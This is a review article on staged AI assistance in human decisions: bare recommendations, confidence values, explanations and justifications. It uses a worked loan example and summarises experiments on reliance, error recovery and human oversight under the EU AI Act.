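# Staged AI assistance in human decisions: recommendations, confidence, explanations and justifications, and the evidence for each

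## What the stages are and why designers separate them

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model produces an output about a case and a person makes the final decision. The person can accept or override the AI's recommendation, but usually has no direct way of knowing whether it is right (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments with human participants, lists loan approval, medical diagnosis, bail and student admissions among the tasks on which researchers have tried this kind of assistance.

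Designers have tried to ease that difficulty by showing more information. The AI can show only its answer, or it can add a probability, an explanation of what drove the output, or a written argument. Each of these levels of assistance is a stage, defined by what the AI shows the person. The central question about any stage is whether people make better decisions with it than without it. Whether it makes them more confident in their decisions or more trusting of the AI is a separate question, and the answer may differ.

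### One loan application, five screens

In a hypothetical example, an applicant asks a bank for a three-year loan of $15,000. The file shows a monthly income of $3,500, existing repayments of $1,100 a month, two missed card payments last year and six years in the same job. The bank has trained a model on its past loans to predict who will repay. A loan officer reads the file and approves or rejects the application.

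| Stage | What the AI adds to the file | What the addition should contribute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | A baseline: the officer's own judgement |
| Recommendation | "Reject." | An answer |
| Confidence | "80% likely to be right." | A sign of when to doubt the answer |
| Explanation | A bar chart: the debt burden and the missed payments pushed the output towards rejection, the six years in one job pushed it towards approval | A means of checking the model |
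| Justification | "With the new loan, repayments would take about $1,600 of a monthly income of $3,500. The applicant missed two payments last year under a lighter burden, so default is likely." | A means of checking the answer |

A recommendation is the answer or action the AI proposes, without reasons. It can be a yes or no, a choice among several categories, or a predicted number, such as a house price. If the officer sees nothing else, they can judge the recommendation only by comparing it with their own view.

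A confidence value is the AI's stated probability, or verbal estimate, that its recommendation is right. It applies to a single case, whereas the model's overall accuracy is the same for every applicant. Its usefulness depends first on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the AI is right. For example, about 80% of the recommendations marked 80% should be correct. Lai and colleagues point out that some deep learning models produce overconfident probabilities. A model that is right on 80% of loans and marks every one "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence values don't help the officer identify which recommendations to doubt. For that, confidence needs to be higher on correct recommendations than on wrong ones, a property that *Beyond Accuracy* calls metacognitive sensitivity.

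An explanation is information about what in the input or the training data drove the AI's output. The bars in the table show feature weights; explanations for text often highlight words instead. Other explanations present similar past cases with their known outcomes, or a counterfactual, which is a change to the input that would have altered the output. In a lending example from Lai and colleagues, the applicant would have received the loan if their income had been $10,000 higher.

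A justification gives reasons in ordinary language for why the recommendation is right. It may or may not describe how the model reached it.

Suppose the officer reviews 100 past applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. The officer alone gets 70 right, and the AI alone gets 80 right. With the AI's recommendations, the officer accepts 72 of the 80 correct ones (90% agreement) and reaches the right answer in 5 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong (25% error recovery). That makes 77 correct decisions, which is better than the officer alone but worse than the AI alone. Complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, requires the officer to correct more AI errors than the number of correct recommendations the officer rejects. Here the officer corrected five errors and rejected eight correct recommendations.

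The eight spoiled cases are examples of under-reliance, which is failing to use the AI when it is right. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong. Where they can, researchers measure over-reliance against what the person would have decided alone, because the AI did not cause a mistake the officer would have made anyway. A stage's added effect is the change in decision quality when designers add one kind of information and hold everything else fixed. For instance, a confidence value should raise error recovery in the doubtful cases without lowering agreement in the rest.

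### Explanation and justification

Explanations and justifications both answer the question "why?", and the literature often conflates them. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, distinguishes the two. It describes a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which does not necessarily aim to show how the decision was actually made.

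An explanation and a justification give the loan officer different information. Suppose the model relied heavily on the applicant's postcode. A faithful explanation would put the postcode near the top of the chart, giving the officer a reason to distrust the model, whatever the merits of this applicant. The written paragraph about repayments could leave out the postcode and still be true in every sentence. If the model instead used only debts and missed payments, the chart would describe it accurately but would not establish that a person who spends 46% of income on repayments is likely to default.

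Explanations and justifications therefore call for different checks. The officer compares an explanation with what ought to matter in a lending decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a widely used explanation method called LIME, describes a medical model that has come to depend on patients' ID numbers. This fault would be hard to find from predictions and raw data alone, but a list of the features behind each prediction would include the ID number. In another of the paper's examples, a doctor sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu, which is meant to help the doctor make an informed decision about whether to trust the prediction. The officer compares a justification with the file and with general knowledge, checking whether the repayments come to $1,600, whether the applicant missed two payments, and whether default follows from that.

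Wording alone does not distinguish explanations from justifications. "The debt ratio contributed most to this score" is ordinary English, but it is an explanation because it describes the model. Lai and colleagues class written rationales as "natural language explanations" and note that some researchers call them justifications. In some of the experiments they reviewed, human experts wrote the rationales. Such rationales cannot describe how the model works, though they may help people judge its answer.

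Both explanations, which are claims about the model, and justifications, which are claims about the case, can be false. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model that imitates the complex one near a single case, then presents the simple model's coefficients as the explanation. The imitation can be poor, and Lai and colleagues note the concern that explanations constructed afterward by a separate method may not be faithful to the original model.

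### Why a person still decides

Even if the AI in the example outperforms the officer, the law is one reason to keep the officer. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) cites a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court held that judges must know the limitations of such tools and should not use a COMPAS score to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison.

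The European Union's AI Act goes further and makes human oversight a design requirement for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's edition of *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), and disregard or reverse it in any particular situation. It mentions interpretation tools but doesn't prescribe a stage, so a bank would still have to decide whether to show its officers a probability, a chart or a paragraph. These duties do not yet bind lenders. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, and under the amended timetable in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring.

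Accountability is a related reason, because somebody has to answer to the rejected applicant. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 86*, a person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can demand that the organisation that used the system clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right to an "explanation" belongs to the applicant and covers the whole decision, while the stages concern what the officer sees before making it.

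The remaining reason for keeping a human decider is accuracy, and it is the most conditional. The model draws on thousands of past loans, while the officer can telephone the employer or learn that both missed payments fell in a month the applicant spent in hospital. If the two make mistakes on different cases, a person who can tell which to believe will outperform both. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines when this happens, which it calls complementarity. It also identifies impairment, where assistance makes the person's decisions worse, and automation, where the AI should replace the person outright. When the person's information and the AI's overlap heavily, people's errors in combining the two do enough harm that assistance is never the best arrangement. It is then better for the person to decide alone or, once the AI is good enough, for the AI to do so. The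 paper also concludes that automation eventually becomes the best choice if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. The accuracy case for a human decider, unlike the legal case, therefore depends on how well people use what the AI shows them, which the stages are meant to improve.

Designers have reasons to add the information in steps. Each addition takes time to read, draws attention from the file and can push the person towards the AI's answer. Lai and Tan describe the ideal as improving human performance with minimal information from the model, so that people keep their agency in the decision. Also, if a probability, a chart and a paragraph are all added at once, nobody can tell which of them changed the decisions.

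### From levels of automation to stages of assistance

A ten-level scale for grading machine assistance comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. Above that, the scale includes giving the human a limited time to veto the action, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human.

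Almost everything on the loan officer's screen is at level 4 of that scale, where the computer suggests one alternative. The level is the same whether "Reject" comes with a probability, a chart or a paragraph, because the scale covers who decides and who acts, but not the reasons a person might have to accept a suggestion.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These functions are also called "stages", but in a different sense from the stages of assistance. Under this division, a system can automate the analysis and leave the choice to a person, for example by marking the important lines in a loan file without recommending rejection.

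Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the ten-level scale has only one dimension, so any gain in automation must appear as a loss of human control. Shneiderman treats the two as separate axes and argues that a good design can score high on both. This matters for staged assistance too, because designers hope that more information from the AI will make people better able to overrule it.

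According to the short history in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), research moved from setting the right level of automation to calibrating people's reliance on individual outputs once models learned from data and their reliability varied from case to case. Lai and Tan's paper, which first circulated in 2018, is part of this shift. It proposes a spectrum from full human agency to full automation, with working screens for the levels in between. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. At the human end, they saw only the review. Next on the spectrum were screens that gave explanations without an answer. These showed either the ten most heavily weighted words, highlighted without revealing whether they suggested a genuine or fake review, or two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake. Further along, screens gave the model's answer, either alone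 or with a statement that the model was about 87% accurate. Others combined the answer with explanations. The answer improved people's accuracy far more than explanations alone did.

For a 2021 survey of such experiments, Lai and colleagues collected more than 130 papers from conference proceedings from 2018 to 2021 and kept over 80 that tested people on decision tasks. They sorted what the AI systems provided into four groups: predictions, information about a particular prediction, information about the model as a whole, and features of the system such as workflow and user control. Confidence values, explanations and justifications all belong to the second group. They also found that researchers often chose tasks because a dataset was available. Many tasks called for expertise, but experts seldom took part, so the person acting as a loan officer in a typical study is a crowd worker. In some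 studies there was no model, and the researchers wrote the AI's output by hand. Individual studies tended to test only a few kinds of assistance, which makes it hard to arrange their results in a single sequence.

The order of the stages is a design convention. Lai and Tan placed explanations before the answer because they ranked screens by how strongly each would sway the person, while the survey's groups are unranked. Other designs spread the stages over time within a single case. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with visual reasoning puzzles in which participants first gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Collecting the person's own answer first shows when they switch to the AI's, which a final decision alone would not. In the 206 trials where the participant and the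 AI disagreed, people switched 81.8% of the time when their own confidence was at its lowest and 35.9% of the time when it was at its highest. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 participants, but it suggests that a recommendation's influence depends heavily on how confident the person was beforehand.

Designers need to test whether a further stage improves decisions, because a stage that sounds useful may not be. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared AI advice on hospital shift plans with and without explanations. Participants valued the explanations, but they accepted about as much advice as they did without them and were no more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that when explanations were on the screen, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. The researchers interpreted this as explanations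 taking the place of independent checking.

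## How studies isolate and measure the effect of one stage

Researchers measure what a stage adds by comparing decisions made with the new information to decisions made without it. They can get both from the same person by revealing the AI's output in steps, or they can randomly assign people to different screens. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports one experiment of each kind, both using the same type of visual puzzle.

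### One person, several answers

The step-by-step method comes from research on human advice, where it is known as the judge-advisor system. In a typical trial, described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a participant makes a prediction and rates their confidence, sees the AI's prediction, then gives a final prediction and a new confidence rating. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them collected a first answer this way.

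In the step-by-step puzzle experiment, participants gave a third answer after seeing an explanation. Each puzzle, from a dataset called RAVEN, shows a grid of figures with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. The 27 participants, all master's students, solved up to 16 puzzles and were paid for each correct answer. The researchers called two different things explanations. In one block of puzzles, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answer with a short written rationale. In the other, DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, gave the answer with a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected its output. The heatmap is an explanation in the strict sense, but the rationale is closer to a justification because it gives reasons to accept the answer.

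| Answer given | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI information | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the recommendation | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the heatmap or rationale | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The recommendation raised accuracy (p < .001), but the material that followed did not (p = .960). Participants' confidence rose only at the last step (p = .010), even though their answers were no better. When the AI was wrong, which is when people most need help, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the extra material appeared. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%.

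Because the same person answers the same puzzle at each step, differences in ability or difficulty cannot account for the change between steps. The design's main weakness is that the first answer may affect the later ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may anchor on their first guess, and that in many real decisions people don't answer independently before seeing the AI's answer. Participants have also already decided what to make of the recommendation by the time they see the explanation at the third step, so the experiment cannot show what the same explanation would do if it appeared alongside the recommendation.

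Asking for a first answer can also make the assistance more useful. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two brain teasers known for their tempting wrong answers. People without AI averaged 33.0% correct, compared with 48.8% for people who could consult ChatGPT from the start and 66.7% for people invited to answer before consulting it. The last group's unaided first answers averaged 38.5% correct, so most of its advantage appeared after people could consult ChatGPT. This group also opened about twice as many of the prepared ChatGPT replies as the group that had access from the start. An experiment that asks for a first answer may therefore overstate the effect the same assistance would have if it were available from the start. However, ChatGPT's replies were always correct, so this study did not test whether answering first helps people catch errors.

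The order of the explanation types also complicates the results. In the reveal experiment, students who began with the written rationales had an early accuracy of 43.1%, against 20.0% for those who began with heatmaps. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory. They also ended each block once a participant's first answers had differed from the AI's four times, so people solved different numbers of puzzles. They did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed, and with 27 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the explanations.

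### Different people, different screens

When participants are randomly assigned to groups, a study doesn't need to collect their answers before showing them the AI's. In the second RAVEN experiment, 100 students each solved ten hard puzzles and gave one answer per puzzle. Twenty worked alone, and four other groups of 20 saw the AI's answer by itself, with a written rationale, with a heatmap, or with the AI's probabilities for all eight options.

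People working alone scored 24.6%, and the four assisted groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Every assisted group did significantly better than the unassisted one, but the assisted groups did not differ significantly from one another. As in the reveal experiment, nearly all of the measurable gain came from the recommendation.

A separate-groups design cannot show whether a particular person changed their mind, or whether someone who answered wrongly would also have been wrong without the AI. It also needs more participants, because differences in ability between people add noise that a within-person comparison removes. Twenty people per group is too few to reliably detect anything but a large difference.

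Randomisation makes the groups of people comparable, but the conditions must be comparable too. In this study, Claude supplied the answers in the rationale group and DCNet supplied them in the heatmap and probability groups, while the recommendation-only group saw five answers from each model. The researchers also selected ten puzzles for each condition so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. A difference between the rationale and probability groups could therefore come from the information shown, the model or the puzzles, so it does not isolate a stage's added effect.

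### Splitting accuracy into agreement and error recovery

Two groups can reach the same accuracy in very different ways, one by following the AI closely and the other by correcting it often. To separate these, let *a* be the AI's accuracy on the cases in the study. People's accuracy is then

accuracy = *a* × agreement + (1 − *a*) × error recovery.

The first term covers the cases where the AI is right, the second those where it is wrong. The AI alone scores *a*. To beat it, as in the loan example, the person's corrections must outnumber the correct recommendations they spoil:

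(1 − *a*) × error recovery > *a* × (1 − agreement).

Dividing by (1 − *a*) gives the recovery rate a person needs:

error recovery > *a*(1 − agreement) / (1 − *a*).

In the five-group experiment, *a* was 0.6, so it took 1.5 points of recovery to offset each percentage point of lost agreement with the AI's correct answers. The recovery needed rises with the AI's accuracy, to four points at 80%, as in the loan example, and nine at 90%.

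| Five-group RAVEN experiment | Agreement | Error recovery | Recovery needed to beat the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 36.3% | 60.5% |
| Recommendation and written rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 23.7% | 57.0% |
| Selective automation (calculated afterwards) | 95.0% | 31.2% | 7.5% | 69.5% |

The 20 people in the probability group got 121 of 200 decisions right, one more than the AI alone would have at its 60% accuracy. They corrected 30 of the AI's 80 wrong recommendations, while people who read rationales corrected 13. The differences across all four assisted groups fell just short of significance for error recovery (p = .055) and well short for agreement (p = .210). These results suggest that fluent rationales can hide errors, but the sample is too small to establish this.

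The researchers calculated the selective-automation results in the last row by applying a rule to the probability group's answers; no participants worked under this policy. The rule used the AI's answer when its top probability exceeded its second by more than ten percentage points, and the person's answer otherwise. The researchers set this threshold before looking at how participants had performed. The rule lost five of the 30 corrections but restored 23 of the 29 correct recommendations that people had rejected. Participants therefore did not fully use the useful information in the probabilities they saw. The policy still needs to be tested with new participants, because this calculation reuses the same 20 people's answers.

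Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of how accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases, and people who follow half of its recommendations score 50%. Two kinds of explanation each raise their score to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they follow 90% and wrongly reject the other 10%. The second explanation raises accuracy only by making people follow more recommendations.

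This pattern can also occur in real data. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants who saw static explanations overrode wrong recommendations in 4.1% of all cases and correct ones in 10.0%, and were less accurate than the AI alone.

The same split clarifies a result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding natural-language explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the rate at which participants overrode wrong advice did not change significantly (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). The researchers caution against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

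In a short test, a person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones can still beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how often this happens. On ten yes-or-no cases with a 70%-accurate AI, someone who follows seven recommendations at random beats the AI 18.3% of the time. If the AI is 60% accurate and the person follows nine, the chance is 40%.

These calculations do not carry over directly to RAVEN, because recovering from an error is harder when there are more options. Someone who rejects a wrong recommendation on a yes-or-no question is left with the right answer, but a RAVEN participant must still find it among the seven remaining options. A recovery rate of 37.5% would be poor on a yes-or-no question but may be respectable on RAVEN.

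### Over-reliance and under-reliance measured against a first answer

Agreement and error recovery describe only final decisions, so they cannot separate the AI's influence from the person's own ability. To separate them, researchers also need the person's first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice. The table continues the loan example with invented first answers. As before, the officer is right on 70 of 100 applications alone and 77 with the AI, while the AI alone is right on 80.

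| Officer's first answer | AI | Final decision | Applications | Judged by the final decision | Judged against the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
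| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | Not counted |

Going by final decisions, the officer over-relied on the AI 15 times. In eight of those cases, the officer had already reached the wrong answer and the AI confirmed it. In the other seven, the AI led the officer to change a right answer to a wrong one.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures based on this distinction. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the right answer when they were at first wrong and the AI was right. For the officer, that is 14 of 22 cases, or 64%. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer when they were at first right and the AI was wrong. For the officer, that is 5 of 12 cases, or 42%. Both measures leave out cases where the AI agreed with the person's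 first answer, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Researchers have not settled on one approach. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten judged over- and under-reliance by final decisions, ten used the relative measures, and two used a third scheme, which classifies all the combinations by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. "Over-reliance rates" from different studies may therefore count different events.

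Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures in an experiment with 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw highlighted words showing what had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of significance (p = .05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, which was not a significant difference. The highlights apparently led more people to abandon wrong answers without leading many more to abandon right ones. The two measures can also move in opposite directions, which a single combined score would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

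### Choices that decide what a study finds

The measured effect of a stage depends on what the comparison group sees. In both RAVEN experiments, people at the recommendation stage saw no confidence value for the individual puzzle. The results therefore show what a rationale or heatmap adds to a bare answer, but not what it would add for someone who already knows that the AI is, say, only 55% sure. If an explanation helps mainly by signalling doubt, a confidence value might help just as much. The same team's study of law-school reasoning questions, where written rationales did help, also used a baseline without confidence values.

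The gap between the AI's accuracy and people's own also affects the results. Unaided students solved about a quarter of the RAVEN puzzles and the AI solved 60%, so almost any way of showing its answer would have raised their scores. The gap also made it hard for them to correct the AI's mistakes. In the brain-teaser experiment the AI was never wrong, so *a* was 1 and people's accuracy was the rate at which they agreed with it. Anything that made them agree more therefore raised their accuracy. People have more to gain from judging each case when their skill is close to the AI's and the two make different mistakes.

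Researchers often determine the AI's accuracy in a study by choosing the cases. The hotel-review AI was 86% accurate overall, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews on which it was wrong half the time. With highlights, people were 56.3% accurate on those reviews, compared with 53.9% for people alone and 50% for the AI alone. That is complementary performance by the usual definition, but it is well below the AI's overall accuracy of 86%.

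Researchers can learn little about error recovery from a study with only a few AI errors, so it makes sense to include many. But the proportion of errors affects which stage appears best. DCNet solves 87.9% of standard RAVEN test puzzles. If the two groups in the five-group experiment kept the same agreement and recovery with an AI that accurate, the formula gives about 71% for people shown probabilities and 76% for people shown rationales. The order would reverse because agreement counts for more when errors are rare. The two groups would score the same at an AI accuracy of about 72%. People might behave differently with a better AI, but when studies report agreement and recovery separately, readers can redo this calculation for the accuracy they expect in practice.

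Researchers also choose whether to give participants feedback. In the hotel-review experiment, participants learned the right answers for two practice reviews but not for the 16 that counted, so they had little chance to discover where the AI tended to fail. Outside experiments, feedback may take years, as for a loan officer waiting to learn whether a borrower repays, or a day, as for a weather forecaster. Feedback may also change how people use explanations, which is tested in the experiments on explanations.

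The choice of participants and tasks also limits the conclusions. Experts are still rarely studied, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Lai and colleagues note that artificial tasks are easy for lay people to attempt and help researchers control confounding factors, but that the results may not apply to real applications.

### Repeated exposure

A single session shows how people use an AI that is new to them, but a loan officer may use one for years. The officer might learn where it tends to be wrong, stop checking it, or start ignoring it after too many false alarms. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines separate effects for these changes.

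The immediate effect is the difference assistance makes to someone who receives it for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has had assistance all along and someone receiving it for the first time. The sum of these two effects is the overall effect of using the AI continuously rather than never, so the overall effect can be positive even when the benefit is shrinking with use. The skilling effect compares how well past users decide once the AI is taken away with how well people who never had it decide. A negative value would be evidence of deskilling.

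Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 trials of algorithm assistance examined whether the effect changed with exposure or lingered afterwards, although every trial gave at least one person assistance more than once. The median trial had 89 decision-makers who made 28 decisions each.

Ignoring exposure can bias the result, particularly when researchers randomise individual decisions so that the same person gets help on some cases and not on others, as they did in 52 of the trials. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and, after long continuous use, people become 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. Each extra recommendation they follow has an 80% chance of being right, compared with 20% for the opposite answer, so their accuracy rises by 12 points. If they receive help on only half their cases, their tendency to follow the AI grows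 by only half as much. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long trial of this kind would miss six of the 12 points. If people instead grow tired of the AI's mistakes and stop following its recommendations, the trial overstates the benefit.

Sequential reveal has a related problem. By the tenth puzzle, a participant giving an "unaided" first answer has already seen nine AI answers. They may have learned a technique from those answers, or they may put less effort into a first answer they expect to revise.

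Wang and Baiocchi propose a design called the stepped double wedge, in which some people always have assistance, some never do, some start at staggered times and others stop at staggered times. Comparing these groups at the same moment separates the immediate, habituation and skilling effects. The design needs a larger trial. In simulations of growing over-reliance, it estimated the overall effect more accurately than randomising individual decisions did, but only with at least about 175 decision-makers when the habit was strong and about 3,700 when it was weak. Even 175 is nearly twice the size of the median trial.

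### Why ratings of trust cannot stand in for accuracy

Many studies ask people whether they trust an AI and also measure whether it improves their decisions, which is much harder. Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole and doesn't determine whether people choose correctly in each case. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but follows the advice anyway because it still looks like the best option available.

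Participants' ratings only weakly predict whether they will follow an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on the system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they accepted its advice. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the AI improved decisions, because following advice helps only when the advice is right.

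Ratings can also stay almost the same when behaviour changes. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw highlighted words were nine percentage points more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one than people who didn't. But the two groups' ratings of their trust in the AI were 4.40 with highlights and 4.45 without, on a seven-point scale.

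## What a bare recommendation adds

A loan officer who sees "Reject" and nothing else learns only whether the AI agrees with them. If it does, the officer will probably go ahead with more confidence. If it doesn't, the officer has to weigh the two answers and decide whether to switch.

### Weighing the AI's answer

The right weight depends on how sure the officer is and how accurate the AI is. Suppose the officer puts the chance of repayment at 70%, and the AI correctly classifies 80% of good borrowers and 80% of bad ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, the officer can multiply the odds. The officer's odds of 7 to 3 for repayment, multiplied by 1 to 4 for the AI's "Reject", become 7 to 12, or a 37% chance of repayment, so the officer should switch. An officer who began 90% sure would end at 9 to 4, or 69%, and should keep their original answer. The break-even point is 80%, the AI's own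 accuracy. To gain from the comparison, the officer needs a rough idea of how accurate the AI is and which of their own answers are uncertain.

When the decision is a number, researchers can measure the weight people give to advice by dividing how far they moved by how far the advice was from their first estimate. A loan officer who first puts the risk of default at 20%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Summarising older research on advice, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser, even when averaging the two views would make them more accurate. A plausible reason is that people know the grounds for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's.

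Anchoring is the opposite error. A person who sees the AI's answer early may start from it and adjust too little. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, found that participants gave the AI's output an average weight of 0.51 and anchored more strongly under time pressure. Giving the AI half the weight could be sensible, but it is worrying that participants moved towards the AI's figure whether the move improved their assessment or made it worse.

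A person who anchors completely on an algorithm's recommendation is useless as a check on it. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) proves this for a setting in which an algorithm ranks some options and a person chooses among those at the top. If the person takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth, the pair is always less accurate than the algorithm alone, however skilled the person is, because the person adds no information but still makes mistakes.

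### Counting the same evidence twice

The officer and the AI often make related mistakes because both have read the same file, but the odds calculation assumed their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose the officer starts from even odds of default. The missed payments double the odds, and six years in one job cut them to a third, so the odds end at 2 to 3, a 40% chance of default, and the officer leans towards approval. The model recommends rejection based only on the missed payments. If the officer treats that recommendation as fresh evidence and doubles the odds again, they count the missed payments twice, raise their estimate of the chance of default to 57%, and reject the loan.

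Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It can also cause harm when the AI agrees with the person. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as verification of a wrong diagnosis.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when double counting makes people worse than they would be alone. They treat evidence as a collection of separate cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap adds up the two sets of evidence, measured in log-odds:

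combined evidence = own evidence + β × AI's evidence.

Here β is trust, and β = 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value. Each party also has a capability, τ, which rises with its accuracy. The AI makes this person less accurate when two conditions hold:

λ > 1 − β/2 and τ(AI) < τ(person) × (β + 2λ − 2)/β.

An AI's recommendation can make decisions worse for people who overlook the overlap between its evidence and their own. If they fully trust the AI, this happens only when they already hold more than half of its evidence and the AI is weaker than they are. Under these conditions, a slightly better AI can do more harm than a very weak one, because it gives them more evidence to count twice. Lower trust narrows the conditions for harm, so some distrust protects these people.

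In the formulas, the direct harm is small. If a person is right 70% of the time, already has 90% of the AI's evidence and trusts the AI fully, an AI of about 61% accuracy does the most harm, and it lowers the person's accuracy only to about 69%. The larger problem is that the person misses out on greater accuracy. If half the evidence overlaps, an AI with accuracy above about 75% is more accurate alone than the same person is with its help. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse than the AI.

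Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both models from 2024. They analyzed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% before seeing the response to 82.4% after. Workers who saw GPT-4o's responses reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. Workers who saw Llama's responses reached 79.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 78.7% Llama scored alone.

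The main problem in these data was that workers gave the AI's evidence too little weight, a little over a quarter of the optimal weight under the model. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they took its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right took GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time and scored 2.6 percentage points higher. With Llama, the same rule scored 1.4 points lower than the workers, probably because the workers, unlike the rule, could read Llama's response and judge its reasoning. Because workers could see this reasoning, ChatBench is not a pure test of a bare recommendation.

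The overlap was also small, an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far below the level at which the model predicts harm. The data rule out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap entirely, but don't show how much of it they noticed. Harmful double counting therefore remains a prediction, and it is more plausible when the person and the AI study the same short file than when they answer exam questions.

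### The hotel-review experiment

The hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, introduced earlier, is early work with a weak model, a linear classifier that weighs individual words and is far simpler than a current language model. It used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half of them genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and half invented by crowd workers. The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the reviews, and it judged 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. A separate group of 80 crowd workers saw each version of the screen. Each worker went through three training examples and then judged 20 reviews, with a bonus for every correct answer.

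| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and the model's answer | 61.9% |
| Answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Answer and highlighted words, shaded by importance | 72.5% |
| Answer and the statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

People who saw only the review were about as accurate as chance. When they also saw an explanation but not the answer, highlighted words produced a small but significant gain, with or without shading, while two similar reviews produced no significant gain. The gain from highlighting may have depended on the training examples, from which one participant had learned that fake reviews often used "my" and "I".

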